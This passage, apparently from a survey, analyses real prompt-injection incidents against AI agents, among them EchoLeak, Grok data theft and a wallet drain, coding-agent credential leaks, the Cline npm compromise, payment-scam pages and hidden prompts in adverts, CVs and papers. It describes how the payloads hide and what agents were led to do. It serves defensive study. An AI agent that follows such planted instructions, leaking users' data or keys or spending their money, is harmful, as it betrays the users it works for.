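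Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of none. Microsoft did not explain how it had checked in the statement that Goldman quotes. The attack was designed to go unnoticed, so an absence of complaints would prove little, but Microsoft ran the preview service and may have had records of the requests. On the available evidence, EchoLeak was only a demonstration, in which a real product followed injected instructions.

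Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a product in actual use, but they also report that nobody exploited it outside research. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but these scores measure what an attacker could do with the flaw, not whether anyone has used it.

On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) called the attack an extended variant of ones that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. It was more serious than those because Copilot had access to so much confidential material and an outsider could start the attack with an ordinary email.

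### The Grok leak

A year later, the security company Adversa AI showed a similar leak in Grok, xAI's chatbot, in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). When the user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains a payload, Grok sends the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, along with everything the user has typed in the conversation.

The page contains an encrypted payload, the key, and a request to decrypt it. Filters that inspect the page's text do not run code, so they cannot read the payload. Grok can run code, and when it decrypts the payload, the attacker's instructions appear as the output of its own program. Adversa AI argues that the model trusts this output more than it would the same words on a web page.

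The decrypted instructions tell Grok to build a supposed second decryption key, which consists of the user's details. Grok then opens a web address that contains this "key". In Adversa AI's test, Grok did this without asking for confirmation or showing a warning.

EchoLeak could expose an employer's confidential files, while the Grok attack exposes what one person has told a chatbot. Adversa AI's title refers to "chat histories", but its technical description covers only the current conversation, which can still be sensitive. In the demonstration, the user had been discussing their health, and a thief who also had their name and location could use such details for blackmail or a tailored scam.

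Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public heard of it, but the Grok flaw still worked eleven weeks after Adversa AI reported it on 3 June 2026. Adversa AI had received an acknowledgement without a date for a fix, and had written twice more in August. It reproduced the attack again on 19 August and published its findings the next day without the working payload. Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026) reports no publicly known case of real exploitation, and no setting that users could change to protect themselves.

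Adversa AI sells software meant to stop such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but its advice follows from how the attack works. It recommends that an agent ask for approval before contacting a new destination and show the user exactly what it is about to send. Encryption hides the payload from filters, but the attacker's address contains the user's details by the time Grok opens it, so a check at that point could stop the request.

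### Agents that work next to the keys

For coding agents, the risk is especially high in automated build pipelines, which test, package and publish software. On GitHub, a pipeline can start whenever someone proposes a change or files an issue. It needs keys for tasks such as uploading a new release to the store where users download it.

Some projects have added AI agents to these pipelines to review code or sort bug reports, so a stranger's bug report can reach an agent running in the same environment as the project's keys.

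The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, tested three such agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes what happened:

- A payload in the title of a proposed code change made Anthropic's agent run commands, extract credentials and report them as a security finding or in a log.
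- Comments on an issue got Google's agent to reveal a complete API key.
- A payload in hidden text got past the defences of GitHub's agent, including a firewall and a filter meant to keep secrets out of its reach. In this case, someone on the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reprints part of Guan's account, explains that GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen keys. The researchers therefore did not need their own server to collect the keys. Letting the agents contact only GitHub would not have stopped the theft, because they need GitHub to do their jobs.

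All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of $100 to $1,337. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and blocked one of the commands the attack used. Google added further instructions for its model. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. None of these responses removed the agents' access to the secrets. Guan said the attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle with a modified payload, though he had not tried to bypass the fix completely.

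These were demonstrations. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports no known use by real attackers and rates the overall impact as medium.

More flaws followed in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) covers a presentation by the security company Novee on how one GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* (2026) describes one flaw in which a crafted settings file could run commands before Gemini CLI had started its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In another, OpenAI's Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one stage of a workflow to the next. PointGuard AI says that nobody had confirmed "widespread" exploitation at the time, so there may have been isolated cases.

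### The Cline compromise

One case from early 2026 went beyond a demonstration. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a workflow in which Claude read and sorted new GitHub issues. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could open an issue and that Claude could run shell commands while analysing it, which he compares to giving every GitHub user access to the command line.

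The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he says that Claude obeyed a payload in an issue title in every test he ran on a copy of the project.

The sorting agent could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it did not have the keys for publishing Cline. The only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's service. But the agent's workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a separate job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace files in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them. That job had publishing keys, which could also publish the official version.

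Willison's conditions were therefore split across two workflows. The sorting agent read text from strangers, while the nightly job held the most valuable secrets. The shared cache connected them, so someone checking each workflow separately could have missed the danger.

Khan tried several times to reach Cline and then published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its keys. One key was for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software packages. Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous claim that someone still had working keys, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

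On 17 February, eight days after the agent's removal, someone used the old npm key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. The only unauthorised change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of separate people or machines involved may differ, since automated systems also download packages and one person may install the same package several times. Rizwan says the release contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also judged the impact low.

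The victims' known losses were small. Users had to remove a program they had not asked for, which can have extensive access to a computer. Cline lost control of a release and had to investigate two months of earlier ones. An attacker could have used the same key to deliver a program that stole users' credentials. Khan notes that Cline's extension for code editors had passed 5 million installs, and the keys for publishing it were also at risk until Cline replaced them.

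It is less certain how the thief got the npm key. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that someone found Khan's public test before he announced the flaw and used it against Cline. The post that LWN quotes also presents the planted issue title as an established fact. Rizwan explains how the attack could have worked and confirms that a third party used the key, but does not trace the theft itself. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that someone misused the key.

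Cline already had a safer way to publish. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software pipelines, found that a legitimate release had come from an automated process that recorded its origin, whereas someone had published the unauthorised one by hand from a user account. The automated process did not prevent this because someone with an old key could still bypass it. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm keys, and each release now requires proof that it came from a particular automated run.

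### One customer file, one cloud key

In a hypothetical example, a software company uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent can look up customer files, run repair scripts in the company's cloud account, open web pages and reply to tickets. A thief files a ticket containing malicious instructions, and the agent follows them.

Suppose first that the thief uses the payload to request another customer's file. The thief receives a name, an email address and the details of an unpaid $3,000 invoice, then writes to the customer posing as the company and asks for payment to a new bank account. If 1% of customers fall for this, the expected loss is $30 per file. The company can't make the information secret again, but the thief can get another file only by submitting another ticket that the agent obeys.

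Now suppose the thief uses the payload to get the key to the cloud account. The thief can then copy the files without the agent, using a script on their own computer. At 100 files a second, the script copies all 40,000 in under seven minutes. If 2,000 of those customers each have an unpaid invoice of $3,000, and 1% of them fall for the same message, 20 customers lose a total of $60,000.

A thief can threaten to publish all the stolen data. If a stolen key allows it, they can also run servers at the company's expense or create a second key that still works after the company cancels the first.

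| Protection | If the customer file leaks | If the cloud key leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key expires after 15 minutes | No difference | Stops a thief who finds the key hours later, but not a script that uses it at once |
| The key can read files but not start servers or create keys | No difference | The thief can copy all the files but can't run up a bill or create another way in |
| The agent and its key can reach only the file of the customer who wrote the ticket | The thief can get only their own file | The thief can get only their own file |
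| The agent can open only approved websites | Stops a leak through a web request, but not through the reply to the ticket | The same |
| The key works only from the company's network | No difference | The thief can't use it at home and has to go through the agent again |

Short-lived keys help most when time passes between theft and use. In Cline's case, the unauthorised release came two weeks after the last signs of tampering. If the thief took the key during the tampering, a key that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time of the release, although a prepared thief could still have published within the hour.

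Limiting the agent to the file of whoever wrote the ticket gives the most protection in this example, because the thief would gain nothing from either payload. It also makes the agent less useful, because it could not compare one customer's problem with similar cases. The company might instead give it wider access to anonymised records.

Blocking unknown websites is easier, but the thief can still receive data in the agent's reply, because the thief wrote the ticket. The company could have ordinary software check each reply for anything that looks like a key. Keys often have a recognisable format, but the thief can tell the agent to disguise one, for example by spelling it backwards. A customer's name and address are harder to catch because they look much like the contents of a normal reply.

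## Making the agent pay

A hijacked agent can send money directly to the attacker, while stolen data earns nothing until the thief sells it or uses it in a second fraud. But few agents can spend money yet. In April, Fortune (2026) described the adoption of AI agents that make purchases as relatively limited. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), only 24% of consumers are willing to let an agent shop and pay.

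### Four routes to the money

The attacker can have the agent send money directly, buy something from a shop the attacker runs, pay a genuine invoice into the wrong account, or transfer cryptocurrency.

| Route | Permission the agent needs | Can the victim get the money back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct transfer | A logged-in bank or payment account | Sometimes, if the provider accepts that the payment was unauthorised |
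| Forced purchase or subscription | A saved card or an open checkout | Usually, if the victim notices the charge and disputes it |
| Changed payee on a real invoice | Authority to pay bills or edit suppliers' bank details | Rarely, unless a bank stops the money before the thief withdraws it |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | A wallet the agent can sign for | Only if the recipient returns it |

Cards give the most protection. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US consumers who properly report an unauthorised payment usually lose at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, and that card networks' rules often reduce this to zero. The issuing bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback, unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised the purchase.

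These rules cover "unauthorised" payments, and it is unclear whether a hijacked agent's payment is one, because the user gave the agent permission to spend. In TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*, Visa's head of risk for Southern and East Africa said that the consumer remains the originating party even when an agent starts the payment, and that Visa's existing rules decide liability case by case. A bank could use the same reasoning to refuse a refund. PYMNTS reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September 2026 that liability for agents' payments was unclear.

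American Express has gone further than most by promising, in *The next generation of commerce*, that it will in the future cover charges caused by "AI agent error". The customer must have used a registered agent, and the agent must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. Following an attacker's injected instructions might not count as an error.

Companies have less protection because the US consumer rules do not cover their bank transfers. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar imagine a purchasing agent whose instructions someone alters before a payment goes out, and ask who could then show what the company had approved. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Sewani presents a payload that changes the payee on an invoice, but both looked at web pages, and invoices usually arrive by email.

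### The Grok wallet

The clearest loss so far involved cryptocurrency. Bankr, a service whose bot moves cryptocurrency for X users, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, which replies publicly.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (May 2026) records that an attacker posted a message in Morse code that got Grok and Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. The wallet held a membership token that apparently widened what it could transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes this token as a gift that the attacker used in the theft. If so, the attacker supplied both the permission and the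 malicious message. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found the token in the wallet before the theft.

Bankr says that about 80% of the money was returned and that the rest is in dispute. A victim can't count on money being returned. The case is also an unusual example of indirect injection, because the attacker addressed Grok openly instead of hiding text in something Grok was reading for a user. It is also hard to say who the victim was, since nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

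### Payment requests found on the web

The payloads that researchers have found on web pages are less impressive. The best known, which Palo Alto Networks found on two sites, is an invisible comment containing a PayPal link, a request for $5,000, and an instruction to confirm the payment. Sewani argues that such exact details show the payload was meant for immediate use, and that its author chose PayPal because a model might trust a familiar address.

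The details are equally consistent with a joke, although the link does lead to a payment page. The payload includes no reason for the payment, and $5,000 would exceed many spending limits and alarm almost any victim. The PayPal account and one of the sites are also both named "shiftypumpkin".

Two other sites request donations through their metadata, the tags that search engines read. Palo Alto Networks found one on a site offering 3D models. Sewani found the other, which uses an invented tag for AI actions and the word "ULTRATHINK", apparently to make the request more persuasive. Both requests link to Stripe, a payment processor. Sewani calls the second a donation scam, but a site owner whose work AI companies copy for free might sincerely want to be paid. An agent that donated would still be spending its user's money without the user's consent.

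The forced "pro plan" looks more like aggressive marketing. The code of an AI service's landing page describes its paid plan, including speeds and request limits, and then gives an instruction to take the user to the subscription page and start a Google login. Palo Alto Networks classifies this as an attempted unauthorised transaction. The service may well be real, and a user who has to log in and enter a card number can stop at either step. However, an agent in a browser with a Google session and a saved card might complete both steps without the user.

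The running-shoe page has the most suspicious design. It offers a "Speedster Prototype" for $45, supposedly half price, payable by card or cryptocurrency. Off-screen text presents the purchase as a critical system override and tells the agent to buy at once to avoid a "test failure".

Someone testing agents might write that, but a thief might too, because a model that thinks it is in a test may assume that no real money is at stake. The wording alone doesn't show which of them wrote it, but the page has since appeared in a list of sites connected to a larger payment scam.

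### The fake Python library

That list is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a technical post on two campaigns. The security company also covered them in its *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July. The first campaign uses fake documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attackers packed the page with search terms so that a developer, or a developer's agent, would find it when looking for help with an error.

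The page attributes the error to a missing licence key, which costs $3. The claim appears in hidden text and in structured data that describes the page to search engines. Some agents may trust structured data more than ordinary text. The agent can pay through a Stripe link or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. If it pays in ether, the page generates a fake key, so the agent may carry on as if it had solved the problem.

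Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, in a sandbox with no real money. The agent's instructions were to help developers and decide for itself which tools to use. Four of the 26 models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 and 90 billion parameters.

Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit, though only a limit below $3 would have mattered. The result is a share of models, so it doesn't measure how often any one of them would pay, but it shows that a modest, plausible request can work on models that are neither tiny nor obscure.

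There is no good evidence that a real agent paid. Zscaler thinks the larger sums the wallet received may have come from earlier attacks. Card payments would appear only in Stripe's records. Even a payment of exactly $3 could have come from a human developer, because the page shows the same demand to people.

Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of these sites is the running-shoe page. According to SC Media, others charged small fees to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Fraud seems a more likely purpose than research. A researcher might build such a collection to compare lures, but one studying agents would have little reason to charge human visitors.

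The second campaign imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address ending in ".auction". Hidden text instructs models to rank the site first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?" and to avoid the word "Auction". The campaign includes no request for payment. The attackers would presumably profit later, when a user trusted the site with access to a wallet.

No model accepted the fake DeBank site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it was the only page provided. An agent that independently looks up a company's official address would therefore be much harder to fool.

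### What a $50 limit stops

The scam's low price makes sense once agents have spending limits. An example with two thieves and invented figures shows why. The first thief spends $200 preparing a payload to make one wealthy person's assistant transfer $5,000. With a 10% chance of success, the thief would take $500 on average, for an average profit of $300.

The second attacker spends $100 on a page that charges agents a $3 licence fee. Agents read the page 100,000 times and try to comply in 1% of those cases, but only 20% of those attempts come from agents that can pay. The attacker receives 200 payments totalling $600, for a profit of $500.

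| Control | Expected profit from one $5,000 theft | Expected profit from many $3 thefts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $300 | $500 |
| Each agent can spend $50 a day | –$195 | $500 |
| Users must approve each payment, and approve 5% of the fraudulent ones | –$175 | –$70 |
| Agents can pay only approved payees | –$200 | –$100 |

The $50 limit reduces what the first thief can take from $5,000 to $50 and has no effect on the second. The limit must apply to the agent's total spending, because an agent that can make any number of $50 payments can still lose $5,000 over a hundred of them.

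With only this limit in place, the second thief could take $9,800 by charging $49 at a time. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media he suspects the campaign's prices, between $1 and $5, are meant to avoid spending limits, fraud alerts and users' suspicion. A person who finds an unexplained $3 charge may not bother to call about it.

Disputes can wipe out the profit from stealing such small amounts by card. Suppose the payment processor refunds each disputed charge at the thief's expense and adds a $15 fee. If 10% of the 200 victims complain, the thief's profit drops from $500 to $140. If 20% complain, the thief would lose $220 if the processor could collect. But a thief who has already emptied an account opened under a false name can abandon it, and cryptocurrency transfers have no chargebacks.

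A list of approved payees gives the strongest protection in the table if it identifies the final recipient. A rule that allows any Stripe payment would also allow the fake licence fee. Payee lists also suit companies, whose agents often need to pay invoices far above $50. If the company matches each supplier to a known bank account and the agent can't edit that record, a payload with new bank details has no effect. However, someone must check every new supplier.

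Card networks can see hundreds of identical charges going to the same new merchant, which gives their automated fraud checks an advantage over controls on a single agent. Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026) gives an example from another kind of fraud, in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations. Attempts rose 35% in a year, but Visa blocked far more of them than before, and losses from card details obtained this way fell 21.4%. The report also lists unauthorised recurring billing as an existing scam, so a forced subscription would not be new to investigators.

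Agents may make such checks less reliable. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* relays the company's warning that fraud systems look for human habits, such as purchase patterns and device history, which agents disrupt. Chargebacks911 sells dispute-handling software, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the concern is reasonable.

### Tying a payment to what the user wanted

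Payment companies are building systems that record what a user has authorised and check payments against it. The simplest approach is to give the agent a restricted card credential instead of the card number. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry date before money moves. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses credentials of this kind. A payload could still trigger a payment within those restrictions, but not a transfer to an unrelated account.

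Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets agents use cryptographic signatures to prove to merchants that they are legitimate and not malicious bots, according to Finextra's *Visa builds trust protocol for agentic commerce*. This is a different problem from prompt injection, because a legitimate agent that has just obeyed a payload would still have a valid signature.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by having the user sign "mandates", digital records of what the agent may buy. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe two modes:

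- **The user is present.** The agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs it. The user sees the details on a trusted screen, which no language model controls, and approves the purchase and the payment. Both approvals contain the same digital fingerprint of the basket, so nobody can reuse the payment for another one.
- **The user is absent.** The user signs a mandate in advance with constraints, such as a maximum price or a list of payees. The agent later signs the actual purchase itself, and the other parties check that it meets those constraints. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

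AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and the protocol relies on the constraints to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. The signatures stop an attacker from altering an approved payment, but not from influencing the agent before anyone approves it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this point about the protocol's first version.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured what an attacker can do in that gap. The researchers ran Google's sample shopping agent with a malicious merchant, whose product descriptions contained instructions to raise a price, add an item or redirect the payment, among other things. With the sample's small default model, 56% of 50 attempts produced a validly signed basket that the attacker had corrupted. Earlier wordings of the instructions had succeeded 14% and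 34% of the time, so rewording them made the attack much more effective.

The sample agent for users who are present left the constraints empty, while the one for absent users filled in a payee list and a price range. Louck and colleagues checked these constraints against successful attacks on 27 models. The attacks used false factual claims instead of commands. The payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling blocked all 534 attacks that would have made the agent pay $401.35 for an item listed at $349. The ceiling missed all 597 unwanted extras because they did not change the total. Catching those required comparing the basket line by line with the original listing.

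A false claim that steers the agent to a more expensive product can get past even that comparison, because the basket matches what the shop displayed. The researchers therefore add a confirmation step for when the user has set no budget and the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable item. It flagged all 68 manipulated purchases they tried. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases without a stated budget, but none of the 8 with one. Stating a budget avoids these interruptions, but it also lets an attacker steer the agent to products priced up to that amount.

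These tests used sample software. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. Google had already given the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, for further development.

Cryptocurrency systems have fewer checks. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website asks for payment and the agent replies with a signed authorisation to transfer stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency. Sites that use x402 normally require payment before delivery, so a demand for money upfront is not a sign of fraud, as *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out. The $3 licence fee would look routine to an agent used to paying this way.

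You et al. ran 31,800 trials on local copies of the software that executes such payments. In x402's usual form, the software enforces the recipient, amount and expiry date that the wallet signed, but it has no record of what the user asked for. If a payload gets the agent to sign a payment to the thief, the software will execute it as signed. Any limit has to apply before the signature. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes one way to do this, using a program that checks each payment against a spending policy.

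Some wallets also allow a more dangerous kind of signature, an unlimited approval, which lets another party withdraw any amount of a token at any time until the owner cancels it. A thief needs to fool the agent into signing one only once, and can then wait to withdraw until the user has added more money.

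## Tilting what the agent recommends or approves

Some attackers need only to influence an answer that the agent is supposed to give anyway. Examples are a seller who wants a shopping assistant to favour one brand of kettle, a job candidate who wants a high score, an author who wants a kind review, and a scammer who wants approval for an advert. A thief, by contrast, has to make the agent do something its user would never want, such as emailing a password to a stranger.

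These attacks work even on agents with almost no permissions. The agent only has to read the payload and give a judgement that somebody relies on, so even a summariser that can't send messages, spend money or delete anything can be made to call a bad product good. A company can't remove the agent's ability to give judgements without removing the reason for having the agent. Confirmation steps are also a weak defence, because a user who approves a purchase may be relying on the biased answer.

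| Who plants the payload | Who uses the agent | What the attacker wants | Who loses if it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A seller | A shopper | A recommendation | The shopper and competing sellers |
| A job candidate | An employer | A high score | Better candidates and the employer |
| An author | A peer reviewer | A favourable review | Other authors and the paper's readers |
| A scammer | An advertising platform | Approval | People who buy from the advert |

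Many of these losers never used the agent, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer one.

### Promotion on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues divided their 1,521 cases of reputation manipulation by request:

| Request | Payloads | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promote a product or other content | 1,040 | 35 |
| Cite a particular source | 542 | 2 |
| Give a positive review | 502 | 85 |
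| Add links to a site | 346 | 10 |
| Favour a job candidate | 48 | 23 |

As before, one payload can fall into several rows. Product promotion has the most payloads, but forced reviews appear on more than twice as many hosts. Almost all the forced citations seem to come from one website, where a single template that presents the page as the authoritative source appears 541 times.

Google found similar payloads, including an intricate one that seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make websites rank higher in search results. A site owner who uses such a tool may not know what it has added.

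Two examples from Palo Alto Networks show how much the stakes can vary. A spa in Costa Rica used hidden text on its site to ask for a glowing review that favoured it over competitors. The operators of a fake betting site used visible footer text to present it as a well-known brand's official site in India and the only one to trust. A person misled by the spa may book a mediocre massage, but the betting site could lead them to give criminals a password or a deposit.

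### The scam advertisement

In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported what it believed was the first real-world prompt injection meant to fool an AI advert checker. It was on a web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Clicking the discount revealed a button that led to a separate sales site. Hidden text told the checker to approve the advert, claiming that new instructions had replaced its old ones and that a compliance team had already validated the advert.

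The page contained 24 injection attempts. The scammer shrank some of the text to zero size, pushed some off the edge of the screen, and put some inside the code for an image. Other attempts used several languages or split a command between page elements. A script decoded one copy after a delay, when a quick scan might already have finished. Another attempt imitated the format of a checker's output and filled in the result as "approved".

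Repetition makes sense for a scammer who can't see which parts of a page the checker reads. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reaching the model, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 24 got through. The actual chance is probably lower, because a program that removes one piece of invisible text is likely to remove others hidden in the same way. Repetition also makes the page easier to catch, since an honest advertiser has no reason to hide two dozen approvals in it.

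Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed success against an advert checker in actual use, so the page is evidence only of an attempt.

### Job applications

Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 payloads promoting job candidates, but candidates send their CVs to employers and hiring platforms, where a web crawler can't reach them. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden injections in 2,030 of 196,682 real CVs, or about 1%.

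In validation, about 14% of the CVs the detector flagged were false alarms. At that rate, roughly 280 of the 2,030 would be wrongly flagged. The researchers still call 1% a conservative lower bound, presumably because they expect the detector to have missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* says the practice is spreading quickly, helped by tutorials and templates. The prevalence figure doesn't show how many of these candidates got a better score or a job.

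*ResumeShield* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions to the model. Many hiring systems sort a CV into fields such as education and experience before scoring it. A false degree fits under education, whereas an instruction may not fit into any field.

*ResumeShield* also cites experiments in which self-promotional text helped when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped helping once many did. To see why, suppose 20 equally good candidates compete for 5 interviews, so each has a 25% chance. If one uses a payload that guarantees an interview, the other 19 compete for 4 places and their chances fall to 21%. If all 20 use it, everyone is back at 25%. While only some use it, the honest candidates have a lower chance of an interview, and none of them could tell that a payload was the reason.

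### Academic papers and court filings

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on the preprint site arXiv. The researchers came from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the reviewer to follow, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

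According to Smithsonian Magazine, *Nature* also found 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two lists probably overlap. Lin considers his count a lower bound because authors could put a payload in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

A good review doesn't prove that a hidden prompt worked, because the model might have reviewed the paper favorably without it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of a real hidden prompt in which the model's review was already very positive without the prompt. When the prompt was included, the model didn't follow the request to leave out negatives.

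In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials and found that simple payloads had a negligible effect on most leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a wordy payload appeared at the beginning or in the middle of one of the longer papers. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. This fits earlier research that Lin cites, in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

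Some authors defended their hidden prompts as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as telling the AI to review a completely different paper. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison, ICML, a major machine-learning conference, said that hidden prompts seeking a good review are misconduct. It compared them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer shouldn't accept it. ICML accepts hidden prompts that only detect AI use.

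The following year, such prompts caught hundreds of ICML reviewers misusing AI, according to The Transmitter (2026). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 506 reviewers. This is some of the best evidence that models follow hidden text in ordinary use. But a model may be more likely to follow a harmless instruction that reveals its use than one that changes its verdict.

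Litigants have also tried this on courts. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes two cases from 2026. In Brazil, two lawyers hid an instruction for a labour court's AI not to challenge their documents. The court's software blocked the text before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers about $16,000. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in tiny white type, but the court did not use AI to read filings. The judge noticed the text on a printout and sanctioned him anyway, because the attempt itself was wrong.

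### Instructions in an assistant's memory

A payload on a web page normally affects one answer. But many assistants have a memory that carries a user's preferences between conversations, and an instruction stored there can influence answers for months. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this memory to promote themselves.

The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons help explain how the practice spread.

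This differs slightly from ordinary indirect injection because the instruction reaches the model as a message from the user. The attacker doesn't have to make the model mistake text on a web page for the user's instructions. The user could read the whole request by hovering over the button or looking at the chat, but someone who wants a quick summary has little reason to.

The attack needs only one extra permission, the ability to save a memory. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It collected the links from email traffic and doesn't say how many people clicked them or how many memories changed. Users can check for planted entries in their assistant's settings and delete them.

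### How much a biased answer costs

For everyday purchases, the harm to each shopper is small. If a payload leads a shopper to buy a $35 kettle instead of an equally good one for $30, the shopper loses $5. A mass campaign could repeat that loss 100,000 times and cost shoppers $500,000 in total, with hardly anyone noticing.

The same request can do much more damage when the decision is important. Microsoft describes two hypothetical cases: a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a planted recommendation, and a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency. Several of the real prompts promoted financial and health sites. A biased medical answer could lead someone to choose the wrong treatment, and a biased hiring decision can cost a better candidate a year's salary.

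Palo Alto Networks rates approval of scam adverts and promotion of malicious sites as high severity, and manipulated hiring and reviews as medium. These ratings are reasonable as a rough guide, but they don't reflect differences within a category, such as whether a payload is in an application for a summer job or for a job as a surgeon.

Checking a second source sometimes limits the damage, as it did when models saw the real DeBank site beside the fake one. Shoppers can likewise compare prices, but a rejected job candidate can't see the other applications.

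### Where marketing ends

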